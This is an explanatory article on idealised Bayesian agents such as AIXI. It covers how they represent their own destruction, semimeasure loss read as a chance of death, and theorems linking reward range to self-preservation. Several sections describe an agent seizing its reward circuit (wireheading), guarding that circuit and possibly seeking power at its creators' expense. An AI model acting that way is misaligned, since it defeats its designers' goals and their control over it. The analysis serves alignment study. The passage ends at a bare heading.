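# Self-Preservation and Sensory-Based Values in Idealised Bayesian Agents

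## The idealised Bayesian agent and two faults in how it values outcomes

An idealised Bayesian agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker with unlimited computing power. It starts with a probability for every hypothesis about its surroundings, revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs that might be producing its data, and its payoff is a numerical reward. No algorithm computes AIXI's choices exactly, so nobody can run it. Theorists study it because it expresses the vague idea of ideal behaviour in an unknown world as a formula.

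The formula places the agent outside the world it predicts. In *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), Rob Bensinger and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky trace two faults in the agent's values to that placement. The agent may misjudge outcomes in which something destroys or alters it. It also values its own stream of inputs, and cares about the world only as a source of them.

### Actions, percepts and hypotheses

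At each step $t$, the agent performs an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward $r_t$. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) identify the agent with its policy, a rule that assigns an action to every history, and the mathematics does not represent the agent's hardware, memory or power supply.

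A hypothesis about the environment, written $\nu$, gives a probability to each sequence of percepts for each sequence of actions. It gives no probability to the actions themselves, which come from the agent. The agent holds a weight $w_\nu$ for each hypothesis and predicts with the weighted average of them all, the mixture $\xi$. Bayes' rule then sets the new weight after any history:

$$w_\nu(\text{history}) \;=\; w_\nu \cdot \frac{\nu(\text{percepts} \,\|\, \text{actions})}{\xi(\text{percepts} \,\|\, \text{actions})}$$

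A hypothesis gains weight if it gave the observed percepts a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight otherwise.

AIXI takes its starting weights from a universal prior, which covers all computable hypotheses and favours those with short descriptions. The usual version sets $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Another version weights programs instead of hypotheses, giving each program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ the weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$. The two constructions agree up to a constant factor. Ray Solomonoff proposed this way of predicting sequences in 1964, and AIXI adds actions and rewards to it.

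A toy case with three programs illustrates the update. Each action is 0 or 1, and each percept is a reward of 0 or 1 with no observation. The agent takes action 1 and receives reward 1, then takes action 0 and receives reward 0.

| Program | Length | Prior weight | Share at the start | Share after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 1 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 4/7 | 0 |
| Returns the action just taken | 4 bits | 1/16 | 2/7 | 2/3 |
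| Returns 1 on odd steps, 0 on even steps | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/7 | 1/3 |

All three programs fit the first percept, so their weights don't change. The second percept rules out the shortest program, and its weight goes to the other two in proportion to their prior weights. At step 3, both remaining programs return 1 if the agent takes action 1. If it takes action 0, only the alternating program returns 1, so the expected reward is 1/3. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore takes action 1. It learns nothing from the result, because both programs predicted it, but taking action 1 again at step 4 will distinguish between them.

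With infinitely many programs, the process never finishes this way. However long the history, infinitely many programs fit all of it but disagree about what comes next. Among deterministic programs that fit equally well, only length determines the weights. Much of the argument over the agent's death depends on this fact.

A program's length also depends on the programming language, or formally the universal machine. This choice does limited harm in pure sequence prediction, because Solomonoff's method never does worse than any given computable predictor by more than a fixed amount. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI, which acts as well as predicts, has no comparable guarantee. It explores too little to correct a bad prior, so it keeps the bias indefinitely and can malfunction seriously. Claims about what AIXI would do therefore often need the qualification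 that the universal machine is a reasonable one.

### The decision rule

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the rule for an optimal action and the prior as separate equations. Combined, they yield:

$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\bigl[\,r_t+\dots+r_m\,\bigr]\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

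The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is the universal machine and $p$ is a program that runs on it. The condition $U(p,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}$ selects the programs that print exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ when $U$ feeds them the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. A program reads each step's action before it prints that step's percept, and it cannot read ahead. Adding up $2^{-\ell(p)}$ over the selected programs gives the prior probability of the whole percept sequence. The percepts before step $t$ have already happened, so the agent updates on them by dropping from the sum any program that got them wrong.

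The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the horizon $m$, the last step that the agent counts. Each reward $r_i$ is part of the percept $e_i$. The sums over $e$ average over what the environment might return, and the maximisations over $a$ choose the best action in response to each possibility. Alternating the two produces a complete contingency plan. The agent takes the first action in this plan, then recalculates.

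### Programs that stop

Some programs print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. Suppose that the alternating program in the table is replaced by a five-bit program of this kind, which prints 1, then 0, then nothing more. It fits the first two percepts equally well and also ends up with a share of 1/3. If the agent now takes action 1, the mixture assigns probability 2/3 to the percept 1 and probability 0 to the percept 0. The remaining 1/3 is not assigned to any percept.

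A probability assignment with such gaps is a semimeasure. Formally, a semimeasure gives each finite string $x$ a non-negative number $\nu(x)$, no greater than 1 for the empty string, such that

$$\nu(x)\;\ge\;\sum_{b}\nu(xb)$$

where $b$ runs over the possible next symbols. An ordinary probability measure has equality throughout. For an environment, the condition applies to percepts under each sequence of actions. The semimeasure loss at a step is the shortfall, 1 minus the total probability of all the possible next percepts, which is 1/3 in the example.

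AIXI has to keep the programs that fall silent among its hypotheses because nobody can identify them all. A program might search for a solution to some equation before it prints its third percept, and there may be no solution. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that approximating the mixture requires listing its members, and that no algorithm determines which programs compute proper probability measures. Martin and colleagues trace the difficulty to the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever finish.

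The missing probability also affects the decision rule. For example, an environment might give a reward of 1 at step 1, then stop with probability 1/2 and otherwise give another reward of 1 at step 2. With a horizon of two steps, the rule as written above counts only histories that last to the horizon. These have a total reward of 2 and probability 1/2, so the value is 1. Recent work mostly uses a recursive value function, which multiplies each reward by the probability of reaching it. The reward at step 1 then counts in full whether or not anything follows, and the value is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. The two versions agree when no probability is missing.

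Martin and colleagues interpret the gap as the agent's estimate of its own chance of death, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide.

### Where the Cartesian boundary lies

A Cartesian agent models its own computation as outside the world, connected to it only by actions and percepts. The name refers to Descartes, who held that mind and body are different substances. In AIXI's formula, the boundary lies between the maximisation operators and the program $p$. Actions pass to the program and percepts pass back through the condition $U(p,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}$. The formula has no other channel, so a program can affect the agent only by outputting a percept or failing to output one.

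The maximisations for later steps represent the agent's future choices. Because they lie outside every program, the agent keeps picking the best available action until the horizon under every hypothesis. The LessWrong wiki entry *Anvil Problem* points out that the definition assumes this even when the destruction of the agent's hardware is predictable. Wyeth and Hutter compare the agent to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no fear that the game will rewrite his mind. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts such a player, Alexei, with Emmy, who is part of her environment. Alexei treats the universe as a function and looks for the input that gives the best output. Emmy cannot do this, because her action is itself a fact about the world she is reasoning about.

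A program can simulate the robot that carries the agent in full detail, including its chip. It can represent damage that makes a command for the left arm move the right one, since the same action then just gets a different response. It can also represent a world in which no command has any effect. But it cannot represent damage to the process that chooses actions, because that process is on the agent's side of the boundary.

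Bensinger argued that a Cartesian agent has no direct way to represent a world without itself, because its hypotheses all concern its internal states and their possible causes. Cyan, a commenter on Bensinger's essay, replied that only the predictions concern the input tape. The hypotheses are programs that can implement whole universes, including universes without the agent. Cyan seems right about what the programs can contain, but AIXI's rule uses only the percepts they output, so anything they contain about the world after the agent is gone doesn't affect its decisions. This weaker version of Bensinger's conclusion is enough for both of the faults that follow.

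### Immortalism

Immortalism is the tendency of a Cartesian agent to expect its percepts to continue whatever happens to its hardware. The usual illustration comes from a comment by Yudkowsky, which LessWrong dates to 15 March 2008. He wrote that AIXI and AIXItl "will at some point drop an anvil on their own heads" to see what happens, because he thought neither could conceive of an outside event changing its own computation. AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers.

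In a fuller version of the story, engineers run AIXI on a miraculous computer and reward the agent for scientific discoveries. The agent does well, so they let it design its own experiments, and it drops an anvil on the computer.

*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue whose character "Rob" represents both Bensinger's and Yudkowsky's views, offers some guesses about what the agent expects. An agent that has only ever seen the laboratory will probably expect to go on seeing it. One that has studied its camera might expect a clearer view once the lens is removed. According to Rob, the agent cannot expect its experience to end.

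Suppose that the laboratory gives a reward of 0.5 per step and 100 steps remain, so that leaving the anvil alone is worth 50. Programs with nine-tenths of the weight predict that these rewards will continue after the blow, for a total of 50. Programs with the other tenth predict that the experiment will turn out well and yield 0.8 per step, for a total of 80. Dropping the anvil then has an expected value of 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 80 = 53, so the agent drops it. In fact the rewards stop and the agent receives nothing. If it had assigned a probability $d$ to that outcome, it would have valued the drop at $(1-d) \times 53$ and refrained for any $d$ above about 6 per cent.

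The agent needs only a modest expectation of its own end to behave sensibly here, and the dispute is over whether AIXI would ever have it. The strong claim that AIXI cannot represent an end at all seems to conflict with its definition, which includes programs that stop producing output. Bensinger replies that programs that halt after the blow must be longer, so they get less weight than programs that carry on. Yudkowsky's remark was a prediction without a proof, and Wyeth and Hutter still describe AIXI's failures of this kind as "commonly asserted" and in need of formal treatment. Bensinger wrote to Cyan that his criticism is very wrong if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one.

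### Preference solipsism

An agent has preference solipsism if its final values concern only its own inputs or internal state. AIXI has it by definition, because its decision rule assigns value only to the rewards in the square bracket, and every reward is part of a percept. *The Problem with AIXI* describes the external world as a latent variable that such an agent posits to predict its observations.

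In this example, an agent has a single camera that points outward. From its shadow, reflections, or a filing cabinet containing its design documents, it works out that there is a computer behind the camera and that one circuit in the computer registers rewards. At first it cannot tell whether its reward depends on the engineers' signal or the state of the circuit, because the two always agree. Once it tests a case where they differ, it finds that the circuit predicts its reward better. The most reliable way to obtain reward is then to set the circuit directly.

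Suppose the agent in the previous laboratory example needs ten unrewarded steps to reach the circuit and can then hold the reward at its maximum of 1 for the remaining 90. Seizing the circuit yields a total reward of 90, compared with 50 for doing science, so the agent seizes it and makes none of the discoveries the engineers wanted. The delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs, formalises this possibility.

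This behaviour is commonly called "wireheading", after the direct electrical stimulation of the brain. AIXI has no aims besides reward, so it differs from the addict the name suggests, who has lost sight of more important aims. A cleverer schedule of rewards would not obviously help. Wyeth and Hutter think it arguable that AIXI would seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they gave it.

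One commenter on Bensinger's essay, jimrandomh, thought the design could not be fixed as long as its utility function (the rule that assigns a number to each outcome) takes only a sensory channel as input. He proposed defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead. Another commenter, matheist, replied that the agent has only its perceptions to work from, so someone would still have to explain how its values come to track the world behind those perceptions.

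### Whose mistake it is

Correct beliefs would fix immortalism but not preference solipsism. If the agent learns what the anvil would do, it values dropping it at 0, against 50 for the alternative, and so chooses not to. If it learns exactly how the reward circuit works, it still values seizing the circuit at 90, against 50 for the alternative, and so still chooses to seize it. Immortalism is therefore a mistake by the agent's own standards, while preference solipsism is a mistake only by the designer's.

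More knowledge can even make the second case worse. An agent that gave the tampering an even chance of success, with no reward if it failed, would value it at 45 and stay with science. If it then understood the circuit better and put the chance above 5/9, it would switch to tampering. Better data or a better prior might therefore cure immortalism but can worsen preference solipsism. In the formula, the anvil problem comes from the weights $2^{-\ell(p)}$, and the circuit problem comes from the bracketed rewards.

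The conclusion about immortalism assumes that the agent values its end less than carrying on. If every reward were negative, an end worth 0 would be the best available outcome, and an agent with accurate beliefs would use the anvil to destroy itself. The two faults can also interact. An agent that has seized its reward circuit has strong reason to guard it, but only if it connects losing the circuit with losing reward, and an immortalist agent may not make that connection.

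Anyone who specifies the values of such an agent therefore faces several choices, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones. The designer must first choose how the hypotheses represent the agent's end, whether as a program that stops producing output or as a state that returns the same percept forever. That end then needs a value, since a definition that omits it still implies one by default. The agent gathers evidence only while it survives, so the designer must consider what it will learn about its end and whether training or a modified prior can fill the gap. Another choice is whether the agent values its inputs or something in the world. An agent that can change its own code and goals also needs a rule for judging those changes. AIXI lacks such a rule, which explains its failure to improve itself, another symptom that Bensinger lists. Finally, the designer must decide whether the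 agent's hypotheses can include the agent itself and which physical events count as its experiences.

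## Choosing how the agent's hypotheses represent its own end

A designer can handle the agent's end in roughly four ways. The hypotheses can leave it out and predict percepts for ever, include programs that halt, or use a special symbol for death. Alternatively, the designer can keep AIXI's usual hypotheses and interpret the probability they leave unassigned as the chance of death. A variant of this last option uses a death state, which returns the same percept for ever.

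| Option | How a hypothesis expresses an end at step $t$ | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| No representation | It has no way to | A method of removing the missing probability |
| Halting programs | The program stops before it prints percept $t$ | A halt instruction, if the machine lacks one |
| Death symbol | The program prints the symbol at step $t$ and ever after | The symbol, and a rule that nothing else follows it |
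| Semimeasure loss | The probabilities of the possible percepts at step $t$ sum to less than 1 | An interpretation of the shortfall |

All but the first can express the end, so the dispute over them mostly concerns how probable the agent will think it.

### Leaving the end out

A designer who wants no representation of the end can't simply delete the programs that fall silent, since nobody can identify them all. The common alternative is Solomonoff normalisation, which rescales the probabilities of the next percept until they sum to 1. With $h$ for the history so far and $a$ for the action just taken, it replaces $\nu$ by

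$$\nu_{\text{norm}}(e\mid ha)\;=\;\frac{\nu(e\mid ha)}{\sum_{e'}\nu(e'\mid ha)}$$

In the earlier example with a silent program, normalisation raises the probability of the percept 1 from 2/3 to 1, and the silent program no longer affects the prediction. This makes sense for pure prediction. Wyeth and Hutter note that the mixture could predict better by redistributing the lost probability, although they see no canonical way to do it.

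Normalisation guarantees immortalism in an agent that can drop an anvil on itself, because the agent acts as if the silent programs were absent, however much weight they have. Xia, the fictional defender of AIXI in *The Problem with AIXI*, suggests that the horizon could represent death, since the agent doesn't care about anything after the last step it counts. Rob answers that the programmer fixes the horizon in advance, while an accident can happen before it. An agent with 100 steps left still expects 100 steps of reward even when an anvil is about to hit it.

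### A symbol for death

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia also proposes adding a 2, meaning DEATH, to the programs' usual alphabet of {0, 1}. This doesn't help by itself, because an agent that treats 2 like any other symbol will predict a 2 and then more 0s and 1s. Attaching a low reward to the symbol doesn't help either, because the agent would regard death as one bad step followed by a recovery.

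Xia therefore adds a rule that removes every hypothesis in which something other than DEATH follows DEATH. The designer can do this without inspecting any programs, by altering the universal machine so that once a program prints a 2, the machine repeats the 2 forever and ignores the program's later output.

At that point, Xia says, the designer might as well admit halting programs, which serve the same purpose and more closely resemble the real event, in which the machine that supplies the agent's experiences stops running. Rob's main objection applies to both the symbol and halting programs. He accepts that a program could express the agent's death in either way, but thinks such a program would get very little weight.

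### The cost of a halting program

According to Rob, for any program that reproduces the agent's whole history and halts when the anvil lands, there is another that reproduces the same history and keeps printing percepts. The halting program is longer because it needs extra instructions to recognise the event and stop. Nothing in the agent's experience can offset this extra length, because its percepts have never stopped before.

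Suppose that the extra instructions take 20 bits and the shorter program has length $\ell$. The odds of halting against carrying on are then

$$\frac{2^{-(\ell+20)}}{2^{-\ell}}\;=\;2^{-20}\;=\;\frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

or about one in a million. Both programs predict everything before the blow equally well, so Bayes' rule never changes these odds. They are the same on the agent's first day as when it picks up the anvil.

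In the earlier laboratory example, the agent would leave the anvil alone only if it put the chance of its end above about 6 per cent, so a chance of one in a million makes no difference. A much smaller gap in length would be enough for Rob's purposes. With 4 extra bits, the chance is 1/17 and dropping the anvil is worth 49.9, against 50 for leaving it alone, so the agent refrains. With 5 extra bits, the chance is 1/33 and dropping the anvil is worth 51.4, so the agent drops it.

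Xia objects that Solomonoff's method can predict an endless blank, since one of its top predictions after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 should be 2 and then zeros for ever. Rob accepts this, but replies that the agent's life before it jumps off a cliff doesn't follow such a tidy pattern. Its past runs of 0s have always been followed by a 1, and its past punishments have always ended. He compares predicting that the sequence terminates to predicting the word PINEAPPLE after a series of numbers.

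He also offers the analogy of someone who has suffered several implausible burns and cuts while trying to make toast, and who should obviously still think the probability that another attempt will end the universe is close to zero. But the person in the analogy has no reason to connect toasters with the end of the universe, while an agent that has studied its own camera and computer may have excellent reasons to connect the anvil with the end of its input. Whether those reasons can affect the weights depends on what the programs contain.

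### When silence takes fewer bits

Rob also argues that a machine able to print 0, print 1 or halt is more complicated than one that can only print 0 or 1. This part of the argument fails because, as Cole Wyeth points out in a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, a program can loop for ever without further output even if the hypotheses include no halting machines. Every universal machine can run such loops, so stopping output requires no new instruction. Only the condition that triggers the loop might require extra bits.

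That condition might also need no extra instructions. A program could simulate the physics of the laboratory and then apply a reading rule: find the next pulse on the wire from the agent's sensor, and print it. When the simulated anvil crushes the sensor, the pulses stop. The reading rule keeps searching and the program prints nothing more, although it has no instructions about anvils or stopping. To print percepts after the blow, the program would need an addition, such as an instruction to show the laboratory as it last appeared whenever the wire is dead. If this addition takes 20 bits, the odds reverse. The agent then assigns odds of about a million to one that the anvil would end it, and it places almost no value on dropping the anvil.

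The commenter Cyan made a similar objection. A program that predicts continued experience after the agent smashes itself has to make an exception for the part of the universe that runs the agent, so it should be longer. Another commenter, itaibn0, replied that any program with much weight must single out that part anyway to locate the agent's inputs and actions. That seems correct, but it doesn't help Rob. If both kinds of program have to locate the sensor, the added length cancels out, and the comparison depends on how each reading rule behaves once the sensor no longer exists.

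Some short rules continue to produce output after the blow. For example, a rule that reports the electrical state of whatever occupies a certain position still applies, because something will be there, perhaps bent metal or air. The agent would then expect noise, but not necessarily low reward. If the noise decodes as rewards of 0 and 1 equally often, the average reward is 0.5 per step, the same as for working in the laboratory.

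The position rule and the pulse rule both fit all the data from before the blow. If they were equally long and together had all the weight, the agent would put its chance of ending at 1/2, and a much smaller chance would be enough to make it leave the anvil alone. Rob's conclusion requires the silent programs to be several bits longer than their rivals, and nobody has calculated these lengths. No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity, and a change of universal machine can shift the comparison by more than the four or five bits that decide the example.

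Rob's general reply to such proposals is that for every program that treats the agent as part of the physical world, a simpler one gives the same account of the past and then diverges. He doesn't show how to construct the simpler program. The most direct method is to run the physical program and override its output after the blow, but this makes the copy longer than the original. His argument works better against programs that only summarise patterns in the percepts, since those don't model a sensor that could be destroyed. If such programs kept most of the weight after long experience, that would settle the matter, but this is also unproved.

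Bensinger also complained to Cyan that a halting program amounts to a prediction that everything ends. This is true of a program that shuts down completely, but the physics program keeps simulating the room, the anvil and the engineers while it prints nothing.

### Semimeasure loss as the chance of death

Rob claims that the agent cannot expect its experience to end. Martin and colleagues don't discuss the dialogue, but their view conflicts with his claim because they interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of death.

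They define the instantaneous loss of an environment $\nu$, after history $h$ and action $a$, as

$$L_\nu(ha)\;=\;1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha)$$

The agent dies at a step if the true environment produces no percept there, and the semimeasure loss at that step is the probability of this happening. This is called "death" because a policy that receives no new percept has no input, so the agent takes no further action. The definition covers any sequence of death probabilities, since for each one there are infinitely many semimeasures with exactly those losses.

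An agent that doesn't know its environment uses the mixture $\xi$, whose loss is the weighted average of the losses of its hypotheses:

$$L_\xi(ha)\;=\;\sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\,L_\nu(ha)$$

Here $w_\nu(h)$ is the weight of $\nu$ after history $h$. In the example with the 20-bit gap, the halting program's loss at the blow is 1 and its rival's is 0, so $L_\xi$ is about one in a million. With the gap reversed, it is almost 1. Martin and colleagues are right that AIXI's hypotheses can represent death, and Rob's stronger statements to the contrary are wrong. But the definition sets no minimum loss when an anvil falls, so Rob's complexity argument could still be correct about the agent's behaviour.

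### The equivalent death state

Death could instead be a state that the agent never leaves. Martin and colleagues define it using a death percept $e^d$, made up of an observation $o^d$ and a reward $r^d$. The agent enters the death state when the environment starts to return $e^d$ with probability 1, whatever the agent does. The observation makes no difference because no action can change what follows, but the reward determines how the agent values dying.

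This seems to allow two kinds of death, because an environment with a death state can also have missing probability. Martin and colleagues show that a value-maximising agent has no reason to distinguish them. From any environment $\mu$, they construct an equivalent death-state environment $\mu'$ as follows:

- The death percept is a new percept, which $\mu$ never produces, with reward $r^d=0$.
- Ordinary percepts keep their probabilities, so $\mu'(e\mid ha)=\mu(e\mid ha)$ while the agent is alive.
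- The death percept gets the missing probability, so $\mu'(e^d\mid ha)=L_\mu(ha)$.
- Once the death percept has occurred, it recurs with probability 1 at every later step.

The probabilities in $\mu'$ now sum to 1 at every step, so nothing is missing. Their Theorem 5 states that every policy $\pi$ has the same value in both environments:

$$V^\pi_\mu(h)\;=\;V^\pi_{\mu'}(h)$$

The proof starts from the definition of value at step $t$:

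$$V^\pi_\mu(h)\;=\;\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k\ge t}\;\sum_{e_{t:k}}\gamma_k\,r_k\;\mu(e_{t:k}\mid h\,a_{t:k})$$

The discount $\gamma_k$ weights the reward at step $k$, $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of the discounts from step $t$ on, and the policy supplies the actions. The inner sums for $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are equal at every step $k$, so the values are equal too. A percept sequence without a death percept has the same probability under $\mu$ and $\mu'$, so it adds the same amount to each sum. A sequence in which an ordinary percept follows a death percept has probability 0. The remaining sequences end in the death percept, so $r_k=0$ and they add nothing.

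For example, suppose that at each step the environment gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise stops. The agent counts the next three steps equally. In $\mu$, the expected total reward is the sum of the chances of reaching each reward, 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.439. In $\mu'$, the agent always receives three percepts, some of which may be death percepts:

| Ordinary percepts before death or the horizon | Probability | Total reward |
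|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 3 |

Multiplying across and adding gives 0 + 0.09 + 0.162 + 2.187, which is again 2.439. The totals are equal because the death reward is 0. If each death percept were worth 0.5, the total in $\mu'$ would rise to about 2.72. An agent that uses semimeasures therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, even though its design doesn't specify that value. The range of the other rewards determines whether 0 is good or bad.

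The theorem also covers Xia's symbol, since DEATH obeys the same rule as the death percept. If DEATH has a reward of 0 and the same probability as the missing percepts, the agent behaves the same way under either representation. The choice of representation can still affect that probability, because a program needs instructions to print a symbol but may stop producing output without instructions to do so.

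A designer cannot always replace a program's silence with a symbol. To print the death percept at the right moment, $\mu'$ must determine that the original program will never print again, and no algorithm can do this for every program. The construction is useful for proofs, but some of the environments it produces are uncomputable even when the original program is short.

Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without an explicit representation of it, let alone one that its designers could read. This follows, at least if the agent's probabilities are accurate. They are also confident that they have captured something general about the death of agents, because two different formalisms agree. The agreement supports this less than it seems to, because it is built into $\mu'$, which assigns the missing probability to the death percept by definition. The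 theorem would hold even if the missing probability had no connection with the agent's hardware.

### Whether the loss matches a real chance of death

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that connection, although they describe the death interpretation as the mainstream view. They distinguish two ways to understand a hypothesis with missing probability. One can take it literally, as an account of a process that may stop. Or one can treat the mixture as a practical method for combining predictions, without supposing that any hypothesis in it is true. On the second view, the missing probability is a defect that arises because some predictors have stopped producing predictions.

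The previous section's program that searches for a solution to an equation before printing its third percept illustrates the difference. If no solution exists, the program adds to the loss at step 3 even though the agent is safe in its laboratory. The position rule makes the opposite error, adding no loss at the one moment when the agent is actually about to end.

The missing probability tracks real danger only if the programs with most of the weight stop producing output when the hardware fails, and seldom at other times. A physics program with the pulse rule does this. The death interpretation therefore depends on such programs being short enough to dominate, which is unproved. The answer to Rob's complexity argument depends on the same assumption. If these programs aren't short enough, the missing probability seems to reflect ignorance more than risk, and the agent may need a different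 decision rule.

### Probabilities for finite histories

Whether or not the literal reading is true, it is at least mathematically consistent. Wyeth and Hutter prove this with an extension theorem, which turns the losses into probabilities of finite histories. They use an unconditional form of the loss. If $\nu(x)$ is the probability that a sequence begins with the string $x$, then

$$L_\nu(x)\;=\;\nu(x)-\sum_{a}\nu(xa)$$

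where $a$ now runs over the symbols that could come next. This is the probability that the sequence runs through $x$ and then stops, whereas the instantaneous loss is the chance of stopping for an agent that has already got that far. In the table above, the probability of exactly one reward is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and 0.1 is the instantaneous loss. For an agent, the symbols are actions and percepts, and the policy and the environment jointly determine the probabilities.

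By the theorem, if $\nu$ gives the empty string probability 1, exactly one ordinary probability measure $P$ on finite and infinite sequences satisfies

$$\nu(x)\;=\;\sum_{y}P(xy)\;+\;P(x\mathcal{A}^\infty)$$

The sum runs over all finite strings $y$, including the empty one, and $x\mathcal{A}^\infty$ is the set of infinite sequences that begin with $x$. A sequence that begins with $x$ either stops somewhere, possibly at $x$ itself, or goes on for ever. The theorem also gives $P(x)=L_\nu(x)$. This follows from subtracting the equations for all one-symbol extensions $xa$ from the equation for $x$. The left side becomes the loss, and only $P(x)$ remains on the right because the extensions account for every sequence that continues past $x$. $P$ exists and is unique by Carathéodory's extension theorem, a standard result that extends probabilities from simple events to complicated ones.

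Wyeth and Hutter's Example 8 uses the alphabet {0, 1}. The empty string has probability 1, and any longer string of length $\ell$ has probability $2^{-\ell-1}$. The strings 0 and 1 therefore have probability 1/4 each, which leaves a loss of 1/2 at the start. The strings 00 and 01 have probability 1/8 each, which sums to the probability of the string 0, so no probability is lost at that step or any later one. The measure $P$ gives 1/2 to the empty sequence and 1/2 to the infinite sequences, which describes a process that has an even chance of never starting and otherwise tosses a fair coin forever.

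The theorem also extends $\nu$ to more complicated events among the infinite sequences, but the resulting probabilities don't always add up. Every infinite sequence begins with 0 or 1, and each of these events has probability 1/4, yet the set of all infinite sequences has probability 1. This happens because the rule counts the probability of stopping at $x$ towards an event only if every infinite continuation of $x$ belongs to that event. The probability of stopping at the empty string, which is 1/2, therefore counts towards the whole set but not towards either smaller event, since some continuations begin with 0 and others with 1.

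The measure $P$ is unique only if we assume that missing probability means termination, so the theorem can't show that this assumption is true of any particular machine. A designer who accepts the assumption can treat each way for the agent's history to stop as a separate outcome with its own probability, and can define a utility function that assigns it a value.

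## Choosing what the end is worth to the agent

If missing probability means a chance of death, the designer also has to decide how good or bad death is. The equivalence with a death state showed that AIXI's standard definition implicitly makes death worth 0. That 0 comes from the recursive value function, in which the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ is

$$V^\pi_\nu(ha)\;=\;\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{e}\bigl(\gamma_t r_t+\Gamma_{t+1}V^\pi_\nu(hae)\bigr)\,\nu(e\mid ha)$$

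where $r_t$ is the reward in the percept $e$. A complete expectation would also cover the case in which no percept arrives. If that case had value $D$, the right side would need the extra term $L_\nu(ha)\,D$, the probability of death times its value. The standard definition has no such term, which amounts to setting $D=0$.

Under the older, iterative value function, an end also cancels the rewards earned before it, which can lead to worse choices. Leike and Hutter (2015) give an example with two actions in *On the Computability of AIXI*. Action $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. Action $\beta$ gives a tiny reward $\varepsilon$, after which the environment continues forever with reward 0. The iterative agent values $\alpha$ at 0 and takes $\beta$, although $\alpha$ earns more. The recursive agent takes $\alpha$. Martin and colleagues use the recursive version in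 their theorems about death.

### Certain death

The theorems concern AI$\mu$, an agent that knows its environment $\mu$ from the start. This separates what death is worth to the agent from how likely the agent thinks death is. Martin and colleagues also assume that after every history at least one action has a non-zero value. Otherwise every action is worth 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another.

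Both proofs use the lemma that if action $a'$ leads to certain immediate death, then $V^\pi_\mu(ha')=0$ whatever the rewards are. In this case $L_\mu(ha')=1$, so every percept has probability 0. Each term in the value function is multiplied by one of these probabilities, so every term is 0.

Theorem 7 states that if rewards are bounded and non-negative, AI$\mu$ never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. Such an action is worth 0 by the lemma. Some other action has a non-zero value by assumption, and that value must be positive because no reward is negative. The fatal action is therefore not the best one.

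Theorem 8 states that if rewards are bounded and negative, and at least one available action leads to certain immediate death, AI$\mu$ takes such an action. Any other action leaves some chance of a percept, which brings a negative reward that no later reward can offset. Those actions are therefore worth less than 0, whereas the fatal ones are worth 0.

This requires every possible reward to be negative. If 0 is also possible, an action that yields 0 forever has the same value as death, and the agent could choose either.

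Theorem 7 also guarantees less self-preservation than its title, "Self-preserving AI$\mu$", suggests. It covers only actions that prevent the next percept. In Leike and Hutter's example, no reward is negative, yet the recursive agent takes $\alpha$ and is certain to end one step later. The theorem doesn't apply because the percept after $\alpha$ does arrive, and after that no action can prevent the end. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent risking its life for a high enough reward.

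### Why shifting the rewards changes behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer can add the same constant to every reward without changing the agent's choices. Theorems 7 and 8 give opposite results for rewards from 0 to 1 and rewards from −1 to 0, even though these ranges differ only by a constant. Leike and Hutter explain that shifting the rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged if the environment is a measure, meaning that no probability is missing, but this condition fails here.

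To see why, add a constant $c$ to every reward. The value of a policy becomes

$$V^\pi_{r+c}(h)\;=\;V^\pi_r(h)+c\,S^\pi(h),\qquad S^\pi(h)\;=\;\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k\Pr(\text{percept }k\text{ arrives})$$

The factor $S^\pi(h)$ is the discounted share of the future in which the agent expects to be alive under policy $\pi$. If no probability is missing, this share is 1 for every policy, so every value changes by $c$ and the ranking of policies stays the same. If some probability is missing, safer policies have a larger share, so a positive $c$ rewards survival and a negative $c$ penalises it.

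Multiplying every reward by a positive number is still harmless, because it leaves 0 unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward is also harmless if the designer uses an explicit death state and shifts its reward too. The shift causes problems when death's reward stays at 0 while the others change. Martin and colleagues conclude that the reward range in a sense determines how strongly the agent is driven to preserve itself.

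### The perilous environment

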